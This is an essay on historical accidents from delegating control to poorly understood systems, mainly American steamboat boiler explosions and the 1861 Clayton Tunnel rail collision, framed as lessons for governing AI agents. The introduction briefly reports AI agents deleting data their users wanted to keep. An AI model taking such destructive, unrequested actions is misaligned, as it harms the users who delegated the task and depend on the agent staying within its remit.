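# Accidents from handing control to systems nobody fully understood, and what they teach about governing AI agents

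## What handing over control means, and how such accidents are studied

Delegating control means leaving a decision or an action to a machine, a rule or a system. For example, the owner of a thermostat picks a temperature once, and the device then switches the heating on and off with nobody present. Delegation is common because it usually works well, but over the past two centuries it has also led to serious accidents. Boilers burst on American steamboats, an automatic railway signal failed at an English tunnel in 1861, and operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misread the state of their reactor in 1979. Blackouts have spread through power grids across whole regions. Automatic selling accompanied stock market crashes in 1987 and 2010, and software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed two airliners into fatal dives in 2018 and 2019. Since 2025, AI agents have deleted data that their users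 wanted to keep.

These accidents caused serious harm that none of the people involved intended, though some of them may have been careless.

### The terms

Opacity means that the people in charge of a system cannot see its state or the reasons for its behaviour. A fuel gauge stuck at half full makes a car opaque, because the driver cannot tell from it how much fuel is left. *Sources of technology failure*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes an industrial case, the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery. An instrument measured the level of flammable liquid in a tall column, but only up to the permitted ten feet. The operators had no way of knowing that the liquid had risen to 80 feet and then to the top.

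In a complex interaction, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not expect and cannot readily see. Suppose a kettle and a heater on the same circuit trip the breaker. This cuts power to the internet router, so the owner can no longer open the electronic lock on the front door by phone.

Tight coupling is a link between parts so direct that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Cars driving nose to tail on a motorway are tightly coupled, because when one brakes hard, the drivers behind have no time to avoid a collision. Designers can loosen such links. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened them, splitting the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

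A system can have one of these properties without the other. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents holds that systems with both will eventually fail, gives two examples in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. A dam is easy to understand, but it has no slack when part of it gives way.

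A fail-safe device is one whose failure leaves the system in its safe state. In a lift, springs press the brake shut and electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car where it is. An interlock makes a dangerous combination of actions physically impossible. A microwave oven, for example, cannot run with its door open. Hospitals use interlocks too. Douglas Starr writes in the magazine Nautilus that anaesthesia became far safer after equipment changes, including oxygen and nitrogen fittings that do not fit each other, so nobody can connect the wrong gas.

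An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little supervision. Someone might ask one to clear the duplicate photographs from a family's shared drive, then go out for the afternoon. The instruction doesn't specify what counts as a duplicate, which copy to keep or whether to empty the bin afterwards, so the agent decides. A thermostat has no comparable freedom. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that these gaps are unavoidable because people delegate in ordinary language, which never specifies everything. They also had 73 experienced users rate different kinds of agent failure, and the failures rated most severe were also the ones users considered hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, not measurements of how long real failures went unseen, but they suggest that agents are most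 opaque where their failures do the most harm.

How much a mistake matters also depends on whether anyone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how it is delegated. It calls for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, deleting a database or executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

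### Four kinds of fault

An accident can be somebody's fault even if nobody meant it to happen, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose that fumes from a gas heater make a tenant ill. If the landlord blocked the flue to drive the tenant out, he intended the harm. If he never thought about having the heater serviced, he was negligent, because he ran a risk he should have seen but didn't. If a fitter had told him that the flue was cracked, and he put off the repair until spring to spread the cost, he knowingly accepted the risk. If a bird nested in the flue the day after a clean inspection, the harm surprised everyone.

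"No villain" rules out only people who cause harm on purpose, like the landlord who blocked the flue. It leaves open negligence, accepted risk and surprise, which call for quite different responses. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that legal systems similarly sort harmful actions into intentional, reckless and negligent ones. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a risk that nobody should have taken.

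Accepting a known risk is not always wrong. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and that more than 3,000 waivers were in force at any time, each allowing flight with a potential problem still unresolved. Two of the shuttles were lost with their crews. Yet an agency that waited for complete understanding would never have launched anything, and most new technology would never have been used if it had to meet the same standard. We should judge an accepted risk by how large it was and whether the people exposed to it had any say.

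Claims of surprise need checking too, since surprise is the most comfortable excuse. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson writes in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, for instance because the firm rewarded speed, even if he did not foresee the particular mistake a worker made. By this standard pure surprises are probably rare. Even Perrow, whose theory is about accidents in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, concedes in *Accidents, Normal* that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the shuttle Challenger were not of that type, because all of them involved large, avoidable mistakes.

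### The problem of many hands

Knowing the kinds of fault does not help much if nobody can say who was responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

An invented example shows how this happens. A town swimming pool has a pump that adds chlorine whenever a sensor reads low. The controller's designer let the pump run as long as the reading stays low, because a crowded pool in August needs a lot of chlorine. The town's buyer replaces a worn-out sensor with a cheaper one, which meets the specification but needs cleaning every week. The maintenance contractor still cleans it once a month, following the schedule he was given. The pool manager makes the fume alarm less sensitive after nine false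 alarms since Easter. One morning a lifeguard notices a strong smell, checks the display, sees that the chlorine reading is slightly low, and opens the pool. Dirt on the sensor has kept the reading low, so the pump has run all night, and a dozen swimmers go to hospital.

The story is set up so that nobody would have been hurt if any one of the five choices had been different. Each choice was sensible enough given what the person making it knew, but nobody had the job of looking at all five together.

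In 1980 Thompson defended personal responsibility against two alternatives, blaming whoever stands at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, which he thought distorted what responsibility means. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. All five people at the pool meet the causal condition, but they differ in what they knew. The lifeguard had a display that contradicted what she smelled, whereas the manager knew that he was weakening an alarm and could have asked why it kept sounding. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it cleared one person it would clear each of the others in turn.

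Still, five small lapses, even added together, seem out of proportion to a dozen people in hospital, and Thompson accepts that in large disasters the harm exceeds the sum of what individuals can fairly answer for. He proposes appointing particular people to watch over the organisation's design, so that if they neglect it, everyone will know whom to blame next time. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to announce such shortfalls in individual responsibility, mainly because of flaws in their method. The dispute matters in practice because an organisation that believes in the shortfall has little reason to look hard for the individuals responsible.

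Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, which Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues later revisited. She found many hands at four levels. No one person at a company is responsible for all the decisions behind its software. Different groups of engineers write the modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, so after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed. Machine learning adds another layer, since developers now build on models that other companies trained, and many people worked on those models too.

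Nissenbaum also described habits that make matters worse. Programmers call errors "bugs" and treat them as outside anyone's control. People blame the computer and then stop looking for other explanations. She answered that a computer can help cause harm without being to blame, just as a bullet plays a causal part in a shooting although nobody would call it guilty. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, which is a fair description of delegation between two people. But if Cooper and colleagues are right that a machine cannot carry moral blame, a person who delegates to an AI agent passes on the authority and keeps the responsibility, regardless of any formal agreement.

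### Accident reports and hindsight

Most of what we know about such accidents comes from official reports. Investigators collect wreckage, records and testimony, put the events in order, and write up causes and recommendations. In the early twentieth century they usually blamed a careless worker, and psychologists designed tests to weed out "accident-prone" people. Starr, in Nautilus, dates the shift away from this view to the Second World War. In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why American bomber pilots kept retracting their landing gear after touching down. On the B-17 the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps were identical and side by side. He attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the problem went away.

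Aviation has since made this attitude a rule. Under *Annex 13* (2024), a standard from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The process is also fairly open to outsiders. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country that lost many citizens may send an expert to visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating state releases, and receive the final report.

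Even so, accident reports keep their main weakness, which is that their writers know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in a 1975 experiment, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Before estimating, some also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, which was false in most cases. Students who didn't read such a sentence gave the Gurkas a 21 per cent chance of winning, while those who read that the Gurkas had won gave them 38 per cent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it occurred, by about 11 percentage points on average.

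The students' view of the evidence also shifted. Those who believed the British had won gave much more weight to the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who believed the British had lost. Accident investigators have the same problem, because they also know the outcome. The lifeguard at the swimming pool had probably smelled chlorine on many mornings when nothing was wrong, but to someone who knows about the accident, the smell that morning looks like a warning she ignored.

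FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three replications of the finding, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the part of Fischhoff's work closest to an investigator's task, in which people who know the outcome try to answer as if they didn't. So the bias is probably real but less dependable than its fame suggests. Fischhoff allowed that some of the shift in judgment might be reasonable learning, since an outcome carries information about what led to it.

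Psychology is one reason not to take accident reports at face value, and the way investigators choose what to study is another. Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal* that they study the plant that blew up. If they find conditions A and B there, they blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and ran without trouble. He also recalls a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that safety inspectors had declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it leaked toxic gas, and about 100 people needed treatment. The inspectors returned, concluded that the plant had been an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

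Reports can also assign blame indirectly. *Counterfactuals and their implications* (van Rooij, 2024), a thesis on aviation investigations, examined sentences about what would have happened had somebody acted differently, and found that they often blame individuals. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, deliberately assigned no blame to the individual officials who had made the key decisions. Thompson thinks this made its report a poorer guide for the people who had to decide next.

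### Five questions

Five questions keep these matters apart when one accident is set beside another. The swimming pool gives each of them a simple answer.

1. What did people hand over? At the pool it was the dosing of chlorine, with no limit on how long the pump could run. The answer should include whether anyone could undo the action.
2. What could they not see? They could not see the true chlorine level, and the display gave them a false one, which is worse than a blank screen.
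3. How long did they have to step in? The pump ran all night, so there were hours, but nobody was in the building. Time counts only if someone is there who could use it.
4. Who already knew of the danger? The sensor's maker knew that it needed weekly cleaning. This question separates surprise from negligence and accepted risk, and it is where hindsight does most damage, so the safest evidence is what people wrote or said beforehand. Knowledge can also fade in plain view, through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from safe practice comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.
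5. Who took the blame? At the pool it would very likely be the lifeguard. She was the last person to touch the system and had the least control over it, a position that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

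## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1860

Before the railways reached the American interior in the mid-1850s, most people and goods travelled there by steamboat. The currents of the Mississippi and the Ohio were too strong for the low-pressure engines used on the east coast, so western boats used high-pressure steam. Eastern engines worked at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch (psi). Western engines ran at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s, and their boilers often burst. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives two counts of the dead for roughly 1818 to 1848. A steamboat captain counted 2,563, and the economist David Denault counted 2,221 in a later review.

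The captain, Thomas Haldeman, saw one explosion from close by. In December 1850, the engineer of the Knoxville turned down a pamphlet on boiler explosions, saying that he understood his business. Later that day, two of the boat's four boilers burst at a New Orleans wharf. The blast threw another boiler through the cabin of one boat and into the ladies' cabin of a second, and the Knoxville's iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third.

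### Why boilers burst at the landing

A western boiler was an iron cylinder lying on its side, about 32 feet long, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two wide tubes called flues carried hot gases from the fire through the boiler. Water had to cover the flues to draw off heat and keep the iron from softening. The water above the flues was typically one inch deep on a steamboat, compared with about 14 inches on a locomotive.

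The engineer could not see that inch of water. He judged the level by opening try cocks, small taps on the boiler, and checking whether water or steam came out. Foam could mislead him by making the boiler seem to hold more water than it did. Floats that measured the level jammed in the muddy river water. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), an economic study of the explosions, a glass tube that showed the level directly became practical only around 1850, when makers developed a glass that steam did not cloud. Pressure was almost as hard to measure. Americans patented almost no steam gauges before 1850. An engineer could calculate the pressure from the weight that held the safety valve shut, but Haldeman thought scarcely one in twenty knew how.

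Most explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues explain that the pump feeding water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the engine stopped at a landing. The crew kept the fire burning, because raising steam again at every stop would have wasted time, and the water kept boiling away without being replaced. Once the water fell below the tops of the flues, the exposed iron overheated and weakened. A pressure that the boiler had held safely all day could then crush a flue or burst the shell.

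Passengers could make this worse by crowding to one side of the boat. As it tipped, water ran through a connecting pipe from the boilers on the high side to those on the low side, which left the high flues dry. When the boat righted itself, the water flowed back over hot iron.

Owners had in effect delegated the water supply to a pump that worked only while the engine ran, so the danger grew while the boat lay still and seemed safest. An engineer often had time to step in, because stops could be long. Some engineers kept the paddle wheels turning slowly at the landing, or steamed in circles while small boats took the passengers ashore. But these methods were clumsy and wasteful, and an engineer who believed that water covered his flues had no reason to use them.

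The dockside explosions were partly foreseeable, because rivermen knew from experience that low water was linked to explosions, even if they could not say why. In 1832 Congress considered but did not pass a bill to outlaw building up steam in a stopped boat without an adequate water supply. From 1832 at the latest, owners who kept the fires burning with no working pump were accepting a known risk on behalf of passengers who could not judge it. The remedy was a pump that worked even when the main engine was stopped. Rivermen called it the "doctor" because it cured the ills of boilers, and it came into wide use in the years just before 1852.

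### The Franklin Institute experiments

Engineers knew that low water was dangerous, but not what to do about it. One popular theory was that hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Witnesses supported it with reports of a blue flame. Others blamed electricity. According to the "flash" theory, cold water entering an overheated boiler turned at once into steam at enormous pressure, so an engineer who believed it might be afraid to add water when the boiler needed it. James Renwick, a professor in New York, thought that even opening the safety valve could cause an explosion, because the sudden drop in pressure would make the water foam up onto the hot metal.

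In 1830 an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed about 60 people according to Langlois and colleagues, or 40 according to Bernhardt. The House of Representatives ordered an inquiry, and the Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work from 1831 to 1836. His team watched through a glass window as water boiled in a small test boiler, and blew up other boilers in a quarry outside the city.

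The experiments disproved the hydrogen theory, since water did not decompose inside the boiler. They also refuted the version of the flash theory in which water meets hot, dry steam. When the team injected water into such steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. The experiments also showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough to make a boiler explode, even with plenty of water inside.

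The chemist Walter Johnson dropped heated iron into water and found that nine pounds of red-hot iron produced about one pound of steam. In a closed boiler, this could cause a dangerous jump in pressure, so people had reason to fear water washing back over dry, red-hot flues.

These results made explosions less mysterious, but they were slow to reach the men who ran the boilers. The Institute published its findings, the best available account of why boilers burst, in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. Few rivermen knew of them. About thirteen years later, in 1849, the Commissioner of Patents issued a report with long extracts, in a printing of 10,000.

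### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

After the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people, Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act did not say what they should look for. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the job. Many inspections were therefore perfunctory, and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler from the outside.

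The 1838 Act also relied on punishment. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence in itself, and crew members could be charged with manslaughter if their negligence killed someone. But few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had too little money to pay damages.

The Act of 1852 set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service and shifted the cost of inspections to the public. Each year inspectors now had to give every boiler a hydrostatic test, which meant filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The test exposes weak iron before the boiler is filled with steam. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots and order repairs at any time. Boats had to have an adequate water supply, boiler plate stamped with its quality, and a safety valve in a locked case that the crew could not tamper with. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped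 the rule that an explosion was evidence of negligence.

It is less clear how strictly the service enforced the pressure limit. Langlois and colleagues give the legal maximum as 110 psi, while Bernhardt gives it as 150 psi and adds that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170 psi.

### The Evans guard

The 1852 Act required boilers to carry an alloy that would melt and let steam escape when the boiler grew too hot, a requirement that led to years of conflict. The idea came from France, where factory boilers had carried plates of tin and lead alloy since 1823. Bache favoured the alloy because an ordinary safety valve responds only to pressure, while a dry flue can fail from heat at fairly low pressure.

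French plates, however, were poorly suited to boats. A melted plate protected the boiler by letting all the steam escape, but a boat without power in a strong current could run onto the shore. Bache also found that steam pressure squeezed out the part of the alloy that melted first, and the rest formed a sandy mass that blocked the hole.

Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh machinist whose father had pioneered the high-pressure engine, worked on both problems for two decades. His 1850 design held the alloy in a closed cup on top of a flue, where steam could not reach it. The solid alloy gripped a small paddle on a stem that led out through the top of the boiler, and a weight pulled on the stem. If the flue grew too hot, the alloy melted, the paddle turned and the weight dropped. This opened a valve that let off steam noisily. Once the alloy had set again, the engineer could reset the device without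 replacing anything.

Haldeman described two occasions when Evans Patent Safety Guards went off. One went off at 150 psi on a moving boat with plenty of water in its boiler. The other went off at no more than 50 psi on a stationary boat, because the water had sunk below the flues. A safety valve set for normal running would have stayed shut at 50 psi.

Treasury officials, who oversaw the inspection service, wanted a device that acted by itself because they did not trust the engineers. Many engineers had served apprenticeships of only a few months, and owners hired them because they were cheap. William Gouge, the official who promoted the guard, saw it as the only scientifically sound protection against their mistakes. Two accidents in early 1854 strengthened his case. The Kate Kearney exploded and killed 15 people, and a flue collapse on the Reindeer killed 38. That April the Treasury persuaded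 the supervising inspectors to require that the alloy be shielded from steam pressure, which favoured Evans's design. Bernhardt estimates that the number of boats with guards rose from 135 just before the Act to between 300 and 400 by 1856, about half the western fleet.

Many engineers hated the guard and had called it an "intolerable nuisance" since the 1840s because it kept going off. On the West Wind in 1842, it went off four or five times on one trip. The engineer reset it each time until he lost patience and fastened down its lever. A flue later collapsed. In 1854, however, engineers at Wheeling, Virginia, reported that the alloy needed more heat to melt the second time than the first. If so, the guard was not fail-safe, because a worn one would not go off when the boiler overheated.

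Some of the opposition was about money. Guards cost 20 to 75 dollars, Evans held the patent, and engineers feared that owners would use an automatic device as an excuse to hire less qualified men. The St. Louis engineers' association, speaking for 280 members, made a better argument. The association argued that the 1852 Act already made engineers pass an examination and answer for their mistakes, so it was unfair to justify the guard by their old reputation for recklessness. It asked the government to judge the device on its merits, and pointed out that scientists disagreed about the melting points of such alloys.

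The government never settled those doubts. Evans died in 1854 without selling the government his alloy recipe, and James Booth, a chemist at the United States Mint, spent years trying to match it. In trials in 1856, Booth's high-pressure alloys melted at least 10 to 15 degrees Fahrenheit above the intended temperature. James McCord, an inspector in St. Louis, collected reports from about 80 boats on which the alloy had melted 10 to 30 psi away from the expected pressure. Gouge replied that McCord had misunderstood the device, which measured heat and so ought to act at a lower pressure when the water was low. His reply was a fair answer to McCord, but it did not explain why the trials had found errors in the melting temperature itself.

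Meanwhile, engineers tied the guards down, and local inspectors let boats leave port without them. In February 1859 the Princess exploded in Louisiana with a guard on every boiler, and scores of people died. Haldeman suspected that someone had tied the guards down, but the wreckage was too damaged to tell. Later that year an engineer swore that Charles Ross, the supervising inspector at St. Louis, had told him to fill the guard with lead. Ross denied it but openly called the guards useless. Howell Cobb, the Treasury Secretary, reminded the inspectors that they had no power to repeal an Act of Congress. Even so, the guards had fallen out of use by the early 1860s.

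It is hard to say whether the guard saved lives. Ross claimed that every high-pressure passenger boiler that had exploded in the West in the previous four years had one. Gouge had counted only four failures among hundreds of guarded boilers, and in two of those the guard had been tied down. Because Ross looked only at boilers that had exploded and Gouge only at those with guards, neither offered a fair test, which would have compared explosion rates on boats with and without guards.

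### Whether the laws reduced explosions

Langlois and colleagues made that kind of comparison for the laws themselves. They divided the number of explosions on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860 by the number of person-miles (people aboard multiplied by miles travelled). They then used a regression to estimate how much this rate changed with each of four factors: time, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and whether a safety law was in force.

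They found no significant effect from the 1838 Act but a large one from the 1852 Act. The model uses logarithms, so its coefficient of −1.049 for the years under the 1852 Act implies roughly 65 per cent fewer explosions per person-mile than otherwise expected (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). The coefficient for deaths, −1.755, implies about 83 per cent fewer.

In 1853, passengers travelled 1,607.9 million miles and crews 686.7 million, a total of 2,294.6 million person-miles. There were 5 explosions that year, or 0.00218 per million person-miles. Based on the pattern before the Act, the model predicted a rate of 0.00950, or about 22 explosions. The same calculation for each year from 1853 to 1860 gives a total of 47 actual explosions, compared with about 131 predicted.

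The prediction for 1853 looks somewhat high, because it exceeds the actual rates for 1851 and 1852. But even at the lowest rate of any year before the Act, 0.00519 in 1846, there would have been 12 explosions in 1853 instead of 5.

The paper is a first draft and has some errors. Its tables give slightly different rates for 1854 and 1856, and only one version gives a whole number of explosions when multiplied by the traffic figures. The traffic figures for 1830 repeat those for 1828, although the fleet's tonnage had grown by more than a quarter. The rate for 1830, the worst year in the series, is therefore probably too high. The paper also reports a score of 5.31 on a test of whether the pattern changed after 1852, but the correct score from its own figures is about 3.9. Both scores are above 2.71, the threshold for a change.

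The finding about the 1838 Act is less secure. Langlois and colleagues did not print the regression that included the Act, and their yearly figures show that explosions fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839, although traffic grew. The average rate over the next five years was less than half the average for 1834 to 1838. The weak inspections make it doubtful that the Act caused this drop, but the raw figures do not rule it out.

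Doctor pumps, glass gauges and stronger boiler ends came into wide use around the time of the 1852 Act, and may also have helped reduce explosions. But they probably spread gradually, while explosions fell abruptly, from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. The Evans guard cannot explain that fall, because the Treasury began campaigning for it only in 1854. Langlois and colleagues think the hydrostatic test was especially important, which is plausible, since it could reveal a weak boiler whatever had weakened it.

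More broadly, Langlois and colleagues dispute the historian John Burke's 1966 argument that private enterprise had failed to make steamboats safe and that public outcry gradually brought in enlightened federal regulation. They argue that travel was becoming safer long before 1852. The rate of explosions fell by about four fifths between the late 1820s and the five years ending in 1852. They also compare steamboats with cars, which killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s. Boiler explosions killed 0.12 people per million person-miles in 1852, though the steamboat figure leaves out deaths from fires and collisions with sunken logs.

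Both sides are partly right. The risk to each traveller fell, but traffic grew so fast that the number of deaths stayed high. By the paper's figures, explosions killed about 100 people in 1835 and about 240 in 1852. Burke was right that the industry's own progress had left a serious problem and that the later law probably reduced it a great deal, but he was wrong if he meant that boats were growing more dangerous to travel on.

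Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their regression cannot show this because it contains no measure of research. Denault's earlier thesis, as Bernhardt summarises it, found that the inspection service could not be shown to have lowered the rate of deaths and injuries. Denault later helped write a paper that found a large effect, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on the statistical model.

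### Boilers and software

The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson compared these boilers with computer programs in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021). She argued that engines had improved faster than anyone's understanding of boilers, and that computers were improving faster than the methods for writing reliable software. Operators got most of the blame for the explosions, but safety valves and fusible plugs failed to stop them because the designers of these devices did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler and assumed that operators would be careful and competent.

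Her point about operators fits the record well. Inspectors blamed the Reindeer's engineer for the flue collapse and revoked his licence, and he died before anyone could prosecute him. But engineers were sometimes partly at fault. The man who fastened down the lever on the West Wind chose to disable a warning, even if the device's bad design made that tempting.

Leveson puts more weight on scientific understanding than the steamboat evidence supports. The Evans guard was based on the best research of its day but still failed, because its alloy was unreliable and its users had reasons to disable it. The hydrostatic test required no theory of explosions. Explosions per mile were also falling while most rivermen still didn't know the Franklin Institute's results. Understanding helped, but people also made boilers safer by strengthening the parts that broke and testing the boilers before use.

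That practical route is harder to follow with software, so boiler inspection and licensing are a limited model for AI. A boiler that holds 165 psi in a test should hold 110 psi the next day, because higher pressure is a harder version of the same task. A program that handles one difficult input may still fail on an easier one. Every copy of a program also has the same flaws, while flaws in boilers varied from one to another. Leveson makes a related point about running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. Engineers borrowed this method from hardware, where it protects against random failures, but experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

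Her advice on regulation holds up better. She warned against standards that require a particular technique before anyone has shown that it works, and preferred general criteria that let engineers choose the means. The 1852 Act contained both kinds of rule. The alloy clause committed the Treasury to one unproven method, and engineers and inspectors resisted it for years. The hydrostatic test set a pressure that a boiler had to withstand and let the builder decide how to meet it. Engineers wanted this test, and in 1853 a flyer signed by "an engineer" attacked a newly appointed inspector for refusing to carry one out.

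## Automatic railway signals and the Clayton Tunnel collision of 1861

Unlike steamboat engineers, who worked beside their boilers, railway signalmen had to make decisions about trains they could not see. By the mid-nineteenth century, British companies had begun to help them with the electric telegraph and partly automatic signals. Clayton Tunnel, on the line from Brighton to London, had both. On Sunday 25 August 1861, one passenger train ran into another inside the tunnel, killing 23 people and injuring 176. It was the worst accident on British railways up to that time.

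### Spacing trains by time and by distance

Train drivers often cannot stop within the distance they can see. In 1876 trials, an express running at 40 to 45 miles per hour needed 800 to 1,150 yards to stop, because most of its carriages had no brakes. Railways therefore need some other way of keeping trains apart.

Early railway companies kept trains apart by time. *Train Signalling*, a guide that the London, Midland and Scottish Railway later wrote for its staff, explains that staff treated the line as clear once an agreed time had passed since the last train. The usual interval was five minutes. But staff could not tell from the elapsed time where the last train was. At Straffan in Ireland, a goods train ran into a broken-down passenger train that had been running half an hour ahead of it, killing 15 people.

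The alternative is to space trains by distance. In the block system, a company divides the line into sections and puts a signalman at each end of every section, with a telegraph between them. Once a train enters a section, no other train may follow until the signalman at the far end reports that the first has left, so a train that breaks down inside the section is protected for as long as it stands there.

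The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway used the block system for about 20 miles out of London. On the remaining 33 miles to Brighton, it relied on the five-minute interval everywhere except in Clayton Tunnel. Captain Tyler, an army engineer who investigated accidents for the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, had already called the five-minute rule inadequate for public safety in a report on another accident in 1856.

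### Three trains in seven minutes

Tyler also investigated the Clayton collision, and *Clayton Tunnel*, his report to the Board, is the fullest account of it. The tunnel is about a mile and a quarter long. Henry Killick worked the south end, where trains from Brighton entered, and a signalman named Brown worked the north end. Killick's signal stood 300 yards in front of his hut. When an engine passed it, the wheels pressed down a treadle beside the rail, which released a catch, and weights swung the signal to danger. It stayed there until Brown telegraphed that the train was out of the tunnel and Killick turned the signal back to clear.

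Trains were running late that morning. Charles Legg, the assistant station master at Brighton, sent off an excursion train from Portsmouth at 8.28 instead of 8.05. A Brighton excursion, driven by Scott, followed at 8.30 or 8.31, and the ordinary London train, driven by Gregory, left at about 8.35. By Legg's account, the gaps between the trains were five and nine minutes, but Tyler preferred the evidence of the guards, drivers and signalmen.

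The Portsmouth train passed over the treadle and entered the tunnel at 25 to 30 miles per hour, but the signal stayed at clear. At that speed the train needed nearly three minutes to reach the far end, and Scott was about three minutes behind. If the trains had been the regulation five minutes apart, Brown would have reported the tunnel empty well before Scott arrived.

Killick also had a bell. In later accounts, including Slater's *Modelling the Clayton Tunnel Disaster* (2025), it rang to warn him that the signal had stuck. But Tyler wrote that Killick could have turned the signal by hand at once if he had noticed that it had not moved and that his bell "did not ring", which suggests that the bell rang when the signal worked. If so, the only warning of a failure was that the bell stayed silent, which a man who had almost always known the signal to work could easily miss.

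Killick said he tried to turn the signal but ran out of time. Tyler suspected Killick noticed the fault only after Scott had passed the signal. At the Portsmouth train's speed, Scott was by then 20 to 25 seconds from the hut. Killick ran out and waved a red flag when, by his own account, the train was 150 yards away, which gave Scott 10 to 12 seconds to react. The train's crew thought Killick appeared even later. Scott shut off steam as he entered the tunnel.

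Tyler pointed out that a collision was still avoidable. The Portsmouth train had gone on towards London. Scott had stopped in the tunnel, and the signal behind him was now at danger because either his train or Killick had turned it.

Then the signalmen misunderstood each other. Their telegraph had a single needle for both tracks. A beat to the left meant "train in", and a beat left and a beat right meant "train out". Between messages the needle hung straight down, so the men had to remember whether a train was in the tunnel. By Killick's account, he sent "train in" for Scott's train as soon as Brown reported the Portsmouth train out. When Gregory's train approached, Killick asked Brown whether the train was out. Brown was thinking of the Portsmouth train and answered yes. Killick thought he meant Scott's, so he turned his signal to clear and held out a white flag, which then meant "proceed".

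Brown, however, said that Killick asked him nothing until after the collision, when a message arrived beginning "the train was not out". Brown took this for a question and answered yes, and the message continued, "no, they are run into each other". Tyler found Killick's version more likely, because Killick would hardly have cleared the signal without an answer. In both versions, Brown knew that Scott's train had gone in and still answered about the one before it.

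Meanwhile, Scott was backing his train out of the tunnel. The rules required him to stay put and send his guard back, but he seems to have believed that the telegraph protected him. Gregory saw two red tail lamps and had time to do little more than reverse his engine. The trains met about 200 yards inside the tunnel, about seven minutes after the Portsmouth train had entered it. Gregory's engine climbed over the last carriages until its funnel hit the roof, 24 feet up, and rescuers took 21 bodies from under it.

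### Who was to blame

Tyler ranked the system of working first among the causes. The company used one needle for two tracks, gave the signalmen no books for recording trains, and spaced trains by time on a winding line where drivers could not see far. He ranked Brown's and Killick's mistakes lower because he thought the system had made them likely. The stuck signal and Scott's reversing mattered even less, since neither would have hurt anyone if Brown had answered correctly and Killick had kept his signal at danger.

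His remedy was to give each track its own needle. When a train was on its way to Brown, Brown would pin the needle to "line blocked" until the train came out of the tunnel, and Killick would be unable to move it. The two men would use a third needle for conversation. With this arrangement, the pinned needle would have shown Brown the answer to Killick's question.

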